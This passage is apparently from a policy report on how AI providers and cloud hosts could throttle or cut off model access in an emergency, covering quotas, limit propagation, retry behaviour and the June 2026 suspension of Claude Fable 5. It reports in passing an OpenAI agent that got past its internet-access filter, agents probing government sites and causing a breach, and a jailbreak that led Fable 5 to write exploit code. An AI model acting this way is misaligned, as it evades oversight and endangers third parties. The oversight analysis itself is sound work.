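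AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* (26 August 2026) describes a quota for each model and region on each customer's account, so AWS could slow Claude Opus 4.8 for one company in one region without slowing anything else. However, it would have to change several quotas to do so. Requests that AWS may pass to other regions have a different quota from requests that stay in one region, and batch jobs and reserved capacity have their own. Bedrock also has two endpoints, the web addresses to which customers' software sends requests, so a customer that AWS slowed on one could switch to the other.

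The effect of a cut would also depend on which quota AWS reduced. By default, a customer's daily token quota is its per-minute quota multiplied by the 1,440 minutes in a day. If AWS cut only the daily quota by 90 per cent, a customer could run at full speed for 2 hours and 24 minutes before it had to stop. A 90 per cent cut to the per-minute quota would slow the same customer from the start.

On the newer endpoint, AWS may also apply internal rate limits that customers cannot look up, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. AWS could probably use them to cut usage in an emergency, but a hospital's engineers would then see requests fail while their published quota stayed the same.

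During an incident, Anthropic might discover that a model had a dangerous fault, but AWS would know which Bedrock customers were using it and how. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition of 4 November 2026 for its European Sovereign Cloud, says that AWS keeps all traffic on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, except for some customers. AWS checks this traffic automatically, may have its staff review flagged traffic, and does not share any of it with the developer. It may suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or does not answer its questions.

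Anthropic has a contractual right to suspend Bedrock customers. The 18 August 2025 version of its terms, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, lets it suspend access to all or part of the service if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on" the service, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. But the clause is poorly suited to an emergency slowdown. A model that helps criminals attack a power company endangers the public, but a customer could argue that it poses no risk to Anthropic's service. The terms also provide for suspending access but do not mention lowering the rate. And because the agreement is between Anthropic and the customer, it does not oblige AWS to carry out the suspension.

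On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models, while AWS checks customers' identities, controls access and sends the bill. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* (20 May 2026) says that Anthropic manages the limits "directly, not through AWS quota systems". Customers divide their use into workspaces, each of which belongs to one AWS region, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* (13 November 2026). Anthropic could presumably lower the limits of every workspace in a region, but a workspace's region does not show where its users are or which machines run its requests. A workspace in Oregon can serve people anywhere, and its requests may run in another part of the world unless the customer has restricted them to the United States.

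AWS still has some control over this route, because customers' requests pass through its gateway, which obtains a credential for each customer and forwards it to Anthropic. By refusing to do this, AWS could presumably stop one customer's use or all customers' use, but it could not slow it. Customers have finer controls. For example, Anthropic shows them how to write an access rule that blocks batch jobs but allows live requests. A hospital could use such a rule to keep triage running while its staff investigated a suspicious batch.

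Claude Platform on AWS also limits agents on Anthropic's managed service to six hours of work without a message from a user, after which they have to wait for one. Anthropic sets no such limit for the same service on its own API. The limit is a weak check, since a customer's software could send the message automatically. But a shorter limit would be useful in an emergency, because it would stop unattended agents and hardly affect people working with a model.

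### Claude on Google Cloud

Google also offers Claude in two ways. In the Google-managed version, Google runs the service, sets the limits and decides when to retire old models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* (10 November 2026). In the Anthropic-managed version, the models also run on Google Cloud, as Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* explains, but customers get the same service as on Anthropic's own API and see their limits in Anthropic's console.

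Google's quotas are less precise than Amazon's. Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models* (28 October 2026) describes a single quota in each location for all versions of Claude Opus launched after 26 May 2026, and likewise for Sonnet, Haiku and Fable. Google could not use this quota to slow Opus 5.5 without also slowing Opus 5, whereas Anthropic could slow just one of them on its own API. A person misusing Opus could not escape a cut by switching versions, though, and any new version would fall under the reduced quota from launch.

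Google also uses broad locations for the newer Claude models. It serves them through global, United States and European Union endpoints, each with its own quota. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models are available in single regions. Google could therefore cut the quota for Opus 5.5 in the European Union but not in Belgium alone, and a customer with a quota on the global endpoint could send its requests through that endpoint instead.

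On 28 October 2026, Google listed default quotas for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, of 500,000 tokens a minute in one American region, 300,000 in one European region and 300,000 on the global endpoint. A customer that used all three could send 1,100,000 tokens a minute. If Google cut the American quota to zero, the customer would still have 55 per cent of that total.

Google can also hold a customer's quota for a group of models at zero. In *Anthropic Claude quotas stuck at 0*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that they could not use Claude Sonnet, Opus or Fable because Google had too little usage history on record for them. Requests to Sonnet failed with a 429 error. This is one customer's complaint about access, but it suggests Google could stop a customer's use of Claude without closing the account.

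The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 seems to have extended to Google's platform, since another forum post, *Anthropic updates on Google Cloud*, said the model would "be returning soon".

### Claude on Microsoft's cloud

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* (26 November 2026), Anthropic operates the service whether it is hosted on Microsoft's machines or its own, but customers ask Microsoft for higher limits. Responses also lack Anthropic's usual headers showing how much of a limit remains.

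Microsoft could probably cut a customer's use by lowering the quota, and Anthropic could probably do so by refusing requests that reached its service, so the stricter of the two cuts would apply.

Either company could therefore slow a customer in an emergency without waiting for the other, but if both did, both would have to lift their cuts before the customer returned to normal. If they did not tell each other about the cuts, a hospital might ask Microsoft to restore a quota that Microsoft had never lowered.

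Anthropic has more control over its most capable models. The option on Microsoft's machines includes only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so Fable and Mythos run on Anthropic's machines. If Anthropic stopped serving Fable, Microsoft would have no copy to serve. This may change, because Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says the company wants both options to offer the same models eventually.

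Anthropic would also be better able to decide whom to slow on Foundry than on Bedrock, because its safety systems flag suspicious content for its own staff to review even when the models run on Microsoft's machines.

### One customer, several routes

Large companies can buy the same model through several routes at once. Claude Platform on AWS draws on a different pool of capacity from both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, and Anthropic tells customers that they can run work on more than one platform and switch between them when one fails. A customer that signs up for Claude Platform on AWS also gets a new Anthropic account, which can run alongside an existing one. The most that a customer can use after a cut is

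maximum use = sum over all routes of limit × (1 − cut on that route)

Suppose a bank can send 2,000,000 new input tokens a minute to Opus 5.5 through each of three services: Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, and Bedrock. The first two limits match Anthropic's lowest standard class on 1 December 2026, and the Bedrock limit is invented. If Anthropic cut the two limits it controls by 90 per cent, the bank's total would fall by only 60 per cent, from 6,000,000 tokens a minute to 2,400,000. The total would fall to 600,000 only if AWS also cut the Bedrock limit by 90 per cent.

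A developer that wanted to slow one of its models everywhere would therefore need help from the hosts that run it. The companies could agree in advance on whom to call and how deep a cut each would make. An AWS manager who received an unexpected request to slow thousands of paying customers might reasonably want evidence before acting, but would have little time to assess it.

The table summarises who could cut what. Customers moving to a rival company's model would be a separate problem.

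| Route | Who runs the model, and where | Who holds the limit | Possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer, workspace or model group |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, on AWS machines | Anthropic; AWS could probably block access completely | Customer, model group, or workspaces in one region |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, on its own machines | AWS | Customer, model, region or any combination |
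| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google, on its own machines | Google | Customer, model family, or global, US or EU service |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic, on Google's machines | Anthropic | Customer or model group |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines | Microsoft; Anthropic could probably refuse requests | Customer or model, worldwide or in the US |
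| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft; Anthropic could probably refuse requests | Customer or model, worldwide |

### Developers' own agents

AI companies also run their models for themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. As a rough estimate, if each agent took a step every 30 seconds and used 2,500 new input tokens and 300 output tokens per step, together they would use 150 million new input tokens and 18 million output tokens a minute. That is as much input as 15 customers could send to Opus 5.5 under Anthropic's highest standard limits of 1 December 2026, and as much output as nine could receive. The real agents may work faster or slower.

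Customer limits do not apply when AI developers use their own models internally. Developers presumably ration chips among their teams, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish those rules alongside their customer limits. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how quickly a company could slow its own agents or who would give the order.

Internal use can cause serious harm. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came from OpenAI's own agents during testing, not from a customer.

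In September 2026 OpenAI paused much of its internal work. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run on 20 September got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Tool use means letting a model operate other software, such as a web browser. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

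OpenAI's managers imposed this pause without changing customers' limits. Token limits could not have made the same distinction, because they apply whether or not the model is also operating a browser. The pause shows that a developer can stop its own work without breaking any promise to customers, although doing so delays its research.

However, outsiders could not check OpenAI's pause as easily as a change in customer limits. When Anthropic lowers a published limit, thousands of customers can see the new figure and test it, but nobody outside a company can see how many agents it is running internally. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart, saying it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

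A developer could make future pauses easier to apply and check by putting its own agents on the same metering system as its customers. Each internal project would have an account with its own limits, and managers could cut some projects' limits by 90 per cent while stopping others. Auditors could then read the records. The weakness is that the people who set these limits would work for the company whose research the limits slowed.

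### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer of an open-weight model cannot slow those copies.

Companies that didn't develop a model can sometimes throttle its use. AWS says it sells Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained and published, through Bedrock. Bedrock sets quotas separately for each model, so AWS could presumably lower them for Qwen as it could for Claude. If a customer instead runs the model on machines rented from a cloud company, that company could take back the machines but would have no token limit to lower. If the customer owns the machines, nobody else has a limit to lower.

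How much this matters depends on the danger. Open-weight models are irrelevant if the problem is a fault in Claude alone. But if a provider slowed a criminal group, the group could move its work to an open-weight model, losing only the difference in ability and the cost of the hardware. It could also avoid the limits by running a commercial model whose weights it had stolen, since the developer's limits apply only to copies that the developer or its hosts run.

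Open-weight models could also make an emergency slowdown less harmful. A hospital that kept one on its own machines could keep drafting discharge letters while commercial services were restricted, provided it had tested the model beforehand.

### How much computing each kind of use takes

Few estimates exist of how AI companies divide computing between customers and research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to answering users' requests. If chip use was roughly proportional to spending, a 90 per cent cut in all customer use would have reduced OpenAI's total by only 26 per cent. The estimate covers one company in 2024, and the split may have changed a great deal since then.

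The share of open-weight models is even harder to estimate. OpenRouter is a company that passes developers' requests to many different models. In a December 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, it found that open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on its platform by late that year. This is a poor guide to worldwide use because it leaves out requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and everything people run on their own machines.

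### Matching the restriction to the danger

The large share of computing that goes to research supports a more general argument that measures to slow AI should apply to the part of the industry the danger comes from. If the worry is that AI systems will speed up AI research until people can no longer keep up, governments should restrict the computing that companies use for research. Customer limits would suit harms that grow with customers' use, such as rapid job losses.

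One proposal combines a hard cap on each company's research computing, a tax that rises as the company approaches that cap, and a separate cap on any single training run. The caps are for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the tax is for dangers that build up gradually.

Customer limits seem unlikely to do much about a danger that arises inside a developer, and they could make it worse. On Epoch AI's figures for 2024, a 90 per cent cut in customer use of OpenAI's models would have freed about $1.8 billion worth of computing. If OpenAI had given all of it to its researchers, their computing would have grown by 36 per cent. A government that ordered a cut in customer use because it feared runaway AI research would therefore need to make sure the freed chips stayed idle.

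A cap on research computing would be much harder to enforce than customer limits, which are already in place. Research and serving customers can use the same chips and models, and an agent that writes code for Anthropic looks much like one that writes code for a bank. A company could label research as customer use, or have a contractor do it through an ordinary customer account. Inspectors would need records of what each machine was doing.

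A research cap would also be too slow for many emergencies. If it limited a company's computing over a month or a year, a group of misbehaving agents at a company well below the cap could run all night without exceeding it. To contain them, the company would need limits on its own agents that it could lower within minutes.

At the start of an incident, nobody may know whether the danger comes from a customer or from inside the developer. If the provider cut only customer limits, hospitals would lose service while the agents causing the problem might carry on. Slowing the developer's own agents first, or at least at the same time, would be safer because it would disrupt fewer uninvolved people.

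## How fast a changed limit takes effect

A rate limit is a number in a provider's database, and lowering it can take a single edit. The new number then has to reach the servers that check requests in every region, which apply it to requests that arrive afterwards. Answers already under way have to finish, and customers' software has to slow down in response to refused requests. Total use settles at its new level only after the slowest of these steps.

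AI providers publish little about how quickly a changed limit takes effect. OpenAI explains in detail how customers should respond to a refused request but doesn't say how soon a changed limit applies. The closest published information is about other controls. OpenAI says extra Scale Tier units work almost instantly, and Google says the spending caps customers set for themselves have a delay of about ten minutes.

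Better evidence comes from failures in similar systems. A faulty quota policy disrupted much of Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, had two large outages late that year after faulty settings spread across its servers. Both companies published timelines, and the table gives the best available time for each step.

| Step | Published time |
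|---|---|
| Staff find the cause and have a change ready | About 25 minutes at Google; 24 minutes and about three hours at Cloudflare |
| The change reaches servers worldwide | Seconds at Google; about a minute at Cloudflare |
| Every server enforces it accurately | None |
| Running answers finish | None |
| Customers' software slows down | None |

In all three outages, finding the fault took far longer than spreading the faulty change. An emergency cut might take even longer, because staff would have to judge from incomplete reports whether a model was causing harm before changing a limit.

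### Counting across many servers

A large provider spreads one customer's requests over many servers, so no single server handles them all. To enforce a limit exactly, every server would have to check one central counter before admitting each request. That would delay every answer, and if the counter failed, the whole service would fail. Large limiters therefore tend to count locally and reconcile the counts afterwards. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of its book on running large services, describes one such system, which combines usage reports from all servers in real time and sends each server the limit it should currently enforce.

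Suppose a provider cuts a customer's limit from 2,000,000 tokens a minute to 200,000, and its servers reconcile their counts every ten seconds. In the first ten seconds the customer could send about 333,000 tokens, although the new limit allows about 33,000. The excess equals a minute and a half of use at the new rate, which matters about as much as the allowance left in the customer's bucket. The servers still need to reconcile, because if 50 of them each applied the full limit without comparing counts, the customer could send 10,000,000 tokens a minute, five times the old limit.

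Databricks sells a gateway for controlling a company's use of AI models. According to its *Apply rate limits to model and MCP services*, each copy of the gateway's limiter enforces limits independently, so short bursts can slightly exceed a limit, especially just after someone has updated it. Over a longer period, average usage settles at the limit.

Databricks also records usage only after the model has answered, so requests that arrive at the same moment can all pass. If an attacker sent 500 requests of 50,000 tokens at once, the gateway could admit 25 million tokens under a limit of 200,000 a minute, then refuse later requests until the allowance recovered. OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed to this because they estimate a request's size when it arrives.

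### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud's Service Control system checks that each API request has permission and is within quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, and Google copies policy changes between the databases almost instantly. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the status page of a company whose checkout system was affected, reproduces Google's full report on the outage. Willison (2025) quoted the main passages in the same words two days after the outage.

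On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the software region by region as a precaution. Nothing failed, because the new code would run only when a policy called for it. On 12 June, an update added such a policy with blank fields, which the code could not handle.

| Time since the update | What happened |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The policy reached every region, and Service Control began crashing worldwide |
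| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | An off switch for the new check was ready to send out |
| 40 minutes | The switch had reached every region, and smaller regions were recovering first |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large region us-central1 recovered |

Google's engineers had already built the off switch into the new code, but they needed 25 minutes to prepare it and another 15 to deliver it everywhere. In us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

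Customers waited longer than the 40 minutes. In a summary the next day, Google (2025) said that the other regions had recovered after about two hours. The *Incident Review* by GitLab (2025), which hosts software projects, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption.

The outage is good evidence that a quota change can spread worldwide in seconds. It is relevant to AI because Google's Gemini service for cloud customers was among the services hit. However, the change was accidental, and Google has since promised to roll out such data in stages, so a deliberate cut in late 2026 might take longer to spread.

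Google's first public notice was late because its status page depended on the systems that had failed. Some customers' monitoring tools also ran on Google Cloud and went down with it. In an emergency slowdown, a hospital could likewise see its triage requests fail long before it received an explanation, unless the provider hosted its announcements on separate machines.

### Cloudflare's two outages

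On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released one change gradually, then turned off an internal testing tool through a system that updates every server within seconds. The second change triggered a bug on its older servers that had gone unnoticed for years, and websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic began returning errors.

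Cloudflare sent the change out at 08:47, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. Alarms went off at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later (Cloudflare, 2025).

The outage was caused by an emergency control, Cloudflare's killswitch for disabling misbehaving rules. Staff had used it several times and followed the written procedure, but they had never applied it to this type of rule. An AI provider could have the same trouble if it had lowered limits for many pay-as-you-go customers but first tried lowering them for reserved capacity during an incident.

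A file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots caused the outage of 18 November. A program rebuilt the file every five minutes, and after a database change some versions were more than twice the normal size. Servers failed because they could not load the oversized versions. Good and bad versions alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. According to Cloudflare (2025), the errors began at 11:20, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

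If a provider recalculates customers' limits automatically, the next scheduled update might undo a cut that staff made by hand. Staff would have to stop the updates before making the cut, as Cloudflare's engineers had to stop production of the file before replacing it.

### Instant change against staged rollout

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published after these outages, explains that a setting reaches 90 per cent of the company's servers within seconds. This lets Cloudflare respond quickly to attacks but also lets one mistake take down the network. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, with automatic reversal if something went wrong. It decided to do the same for settings, and argued that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary".

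By 2026 Cloudflare had a system that releases most internal settings gradually, watches for errors and undoes faulty changes. This makes outages less likely, but it could weaken an emergency throttle. Suppose a provider applied a 90 per cent cut to 1 per cent of its servers immediately, 10 per cent after ten minutes, 50 per cent after twenty and all of them after half an hour. Even if every customer were running at its limit, total use over that half hour would fall by only about 18 per cent, which would hardly slow an attack that finished in that time.

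An automatic monitoring system could also reverse the cut. A throttle refuses requests, and a system that counted refusals as errors would detect a sudden rise in errors and restore the old limits. The provider would need to configure the system beforehand with the refusals to expect.

One solution is to prepare in stages and make only the final step instant. The provider could copy the reduced limits to every server over several days and test them on a few real accounts. In an emergency, it would send one short signal telling the servers to use them. The tests would have to run the same code as a real cut, since Google's faulty check reached every region without ever running.

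Staff would also need to be able to reach the systems that set the limits. Cloudflare's own security tools kept some engineers from the systems they needed to repair, so the company built backup access for 18 important services and practised with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. An AI provider whose engineers rely on its models to operate its servers should check that they can lower the limits without those models.

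### When the limiter itself fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a limiter should do if it loses its list of limits or its record of use. It can fail open, admitting every request, or fail closed, refusing every request. Google's outage had the effect of failing closed, because customers well within their quotas could not get through. Google repaired it by bypassing the faulty check, and promised that in future Service Control would keep serving requests when a check failed.

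Cloudflare prefers an intermediate option, which it calls "fail stale". A server that receives unusable settings keeps the last good ones. If it has no earlier settings to keep, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service would be better than no service.

Failing open, or letting requests through when the limiter breaks, is sensible on an ordinary day, when a few minutes of uncounted use cost the provider little and refusing everyone could stop a hospital's work. During an emergency, it would remove the cut whenever the limiter broke. The cut might itself help break the limiter by setting off a flood of repeated requests, and an attacker could try to overload it.

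Failing stale keeps a cut in place only on servers that have already received it. A server that lost contact before the cut would keep the old, higher limit, so a region with a network fault could run at full speed while the rest of the world slowed. A server that lost contact during the cut would keep refusing work after the emergency ended. Staff would have to check the limits in force in each region, both when imposing the cut and when lifting it.

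Software can also keep running with a wrong value. In November 2025, Cloudflare's older servers stayed up but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people. A blank limit carries a similar risk, since one program might read it as no limit and another as a limit of zero.

### Retries

Software that gets a 429 error usually retries with exponential backoff, waiting longer after each failure. Programs that failed at the same moment and waited equally long would all retry at once, so engineers add a random delay, known as jitter. Service Control had no such delay when it restarted in us-central1.

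OpenAI advises customers to treat the wait in its Retry-After header as a minimum and add a small random delay. Its libraries handle long waits differently, and some may return an error if the wait exceeds their maximum. A provider that expected a cut in limits to last all afternoon could specify long waits to hold off repeated requests, but some customers' programs would then stop with an error.

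Refusing requests also uses resources, and Google warns that a server can become overloaded while spending most of its processing power on refusals. With AI models, the strain would probably fall on the machines that check the limits and not on the chips that generate answers, because a refused request never reaches those chips.

Retries add most load when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose a hospital's letter program tries each letter up to three times. It sends the letters through a gateway that also tries three times, and the gateway uses a library that does the same. If every attempt fails, one letter produces 27 requests:

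requests = tries per layer ^ number of layers

With five layers the total is 243. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* uses this example to explain why an overloaded database may never recover.

If the hospital sends 100 letters a minute and a cut lets only 10 through, the other 90 could cause 2,430 refused requests if several layers of software retry, or 270 if only one does. Backoff would spread these requests over several minutes, but at OpenAI they would still use up some of the hospital's reduced allowance. Amazon therefore recommends retrying at a single layer, and OpenAI warns customers to allow for the retries its libraries already make.

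Customers can also limit retries. Google describes a rule that allows three attempts per request, under which a badly overloaded service receives almost three times its normal load. If retries are also capped at a tenth of each client's requests, the load rises to only about 1.1 times normal.

AWS's Python library retries throttled requests automatically. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a default setting with backoff, jitter and a quota on retries. A second setting, adaptive, can also delay a first attempt when the service is refusing many requests, so a customer using it would slow down sooner after a limit was cut than one using the default.

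Some customers use a circuit breaker, which stops all calls to a service once too many fail. If a provider refused half of such a customer's requests, the customer's software might stop sending the other half, turning a partial cut into a complete one. Amazon cautions that circuit breakers are hard to test and can lengthen recovery. A provider that meant to halve a hospital's use would have no direct way to tell that the hospital's software had stopped sending requests.

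Software that adjusts its request rate in response to refusals wastes fewer requests. Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025), in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, tested this on a simulated service that admitted 500 requests in five minutes. Several programs shared the limit and could not see one another's use. In their method, each program speeds up after a success and halves its rate after a refusal.

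In a test with 800 requests from a real search log, this method produced 70 per cent fewer 429 errors than plain exponential backoff but took 21 per cent longer to finish. When the programs also shared reports of refusals through a separate server, errors fell by 93 per cent and the work took 28 per cent longer. Every request in the test counted equally against the limit, and the largest trial had 100 clients, so the reduction in errors could be quite different for AI requests, which vary widely in length.

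When an emergency ends, customers also have to find out that they can speed up again. Google's internal clients start refusing some of their own requests when the number they attempted in the last two minutes reaches twice the number the service accepted. A stricter ratio could save computing, but Google prefers this one because it lets more requests reach the service, so clients discover sooner that it has recovered.

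### Long agent runs and long answers

A lowered limit affects a job when the job next sends a request. OpenAI returns rate-limit errors before an answer starts to arrive, so an answer already under way would normally continue. During Google's outage, existing streams likewise continued while new requests failed.

Agents run into a new limit quickly because they make many short requests. A coding agent that takes a step every 30 seconds will reach it within 30 seconds of the servers receiving the change, although the agent may first use up any allowance left in the bucket. If the agent was already running at its limit, a 90 per cent cut would stretch a 200-step task from 100 minutes to nearly 17 hours.

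A lowered limit may not affect a long answer already in progress. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 30,000 tokens takes ten minutes. If a customer had 1,000 such answers in progress, each at a random point, the model would write about 15 million more tokens after the cut. To stop them, the provider would have to close the connections, which would waste the computing already done and leave the customer with half-finished documents. That would be worthwhile only if the answers themselves might be dangerous.

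Lowering a limit also does not stop programs that an agent has already started. For example, a script that copies files from a stolen account can run to the end without sending another request to the model. Only someone who controls the machine running the script or the account it copies from can stop it.

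## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide because the US government had barred foreigners from using them. Its other models kept running. Although Anthropic withdrew the models instead of slowing them, the episode is evidence of how quickly a provider can cut off a model and why it may be unable to cut off only some users.

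### The order

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme where organisations use Anthropic's models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials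 referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

Anthropic and the administration describe the next day differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

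The order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before Anthropic could supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reprints this wording from Bloomberg. The order also covered "deemed exports", releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. It applied until further notice, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

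Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). That helps explain how the government could act within a day of Jassy's call.

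The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly objects that someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

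### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The order covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A user's internet address gives a rough location, which helps a provider enforce a rule such as Anthropic's ban on use from within China. But it does not establish nationality, since a French citizen may be working in Boston. Asking users to declare their nationality would have been quick, but Anthropic could not have relied on the answers when a wrong one might expose it to prosecution. Even a check that was 99% accurate would misjudge a million people in every hundred million, and Anthropic says Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions.

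API customers would have been even harder to sort by nationality, because Anthropic usually sees only the account and not the people using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the restriction could also reach internal tools and autonomous agents that call the models on someone's behalf. The law firm advised them to identify which of their users were foreign nationals, which a large company would struggle to do in one evening.

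Anthropic could cut off access selectively when the government named an organisation. Some weeks before the June order, officials asked it to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. The June order did not lead to a selective cut because it depended on a fact about each person that Anthropic did not record.

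The same problem would arise if a government ordered providers to slow foreign users. Providers would still be guessing who is foreign, though mistakes would do less harm because a person wrongly slowed would still get some answers. An order could instead use categories that providers already record, such as account, model, usage tier or cloud region, or it could slow everyone, which requires no identity data.

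### How long the cut-off took

*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes the most precise measurement, in which Simon Willison's script sent Fable 5 a one-word message through the API about once a minute until a request failed. The outage trackers IsDown and Pingoru kept copies of the companies' notices. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) has Anthropic's, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has Amazon's. The table converts their times to Eastern Time.

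| Eastern Time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order | |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat and coding products | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
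| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's API requests begin to fail | 4 h 38 min |
| 4:25 a.m., 13 June | Netlify, a web-hosting company, reports that requests to Fable 5 through its AI gateway are failing | 11 h 4 min |

Willison's log covers a single account, and others may have lost access earlier or later. The log is consistent with Axios's report that users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's notice was premature, at least for Willison, who kept his API access for another 69 minutes.

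Anthropic probably spent most of the four and a half hours talking and deciding. Amodei and other Anthropic officials were still arguing with the administration after they learned that the controls were coming. The settings change that caused Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 reached its whole network in about a minute, so Anthropic's engineers may have needed much less time than the table suggests. Anthropic has not published what time it decided to comply.

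The AWS notice confirms that Anthropic depended on Amazon to withdraw its models from Bedrock, where AWS runs them. AWS complied the same evening, but the decision was easy because Anthropic could point to a government order that was already public. AWS might have asked more questions about a request based only on Anthropic's own suspicions. The notice does not give the exact time Bedrock customers lost access.

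Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry platform do not appear to have published a cut-off time. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, said only that it suspended Fable 5 in all versions of its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June.

### What customers saw

Willison's software received a 404 (not found) error with a message naming Claude Opus 4.8 as a replacement and linking to Anthropic's statement. A 404 suits a withdrawal better than a 429 (too many requests), which would have prompted clients to retry. Anthropic evidently wrote this message within a few hours, so it could presumably write one as quickly for an emergency cut in limits.

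VentureBeat's *Anthropic blocks all public access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that running sessions would end and new queries would go to older models. Willison's API request failed, however, so if Anthropic did redirect queries, it was not doing so on the API.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had to remove it themselves. GitLab's users could still select the model in its chat assistant, but they got an error when they did. Error rates stayed high until engineers deployed a fix that removed Fable 5 from the list, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Users had to choose another model by hand. Netlify first posted a notice more than six hours after Willison lost access. It marked the problem resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

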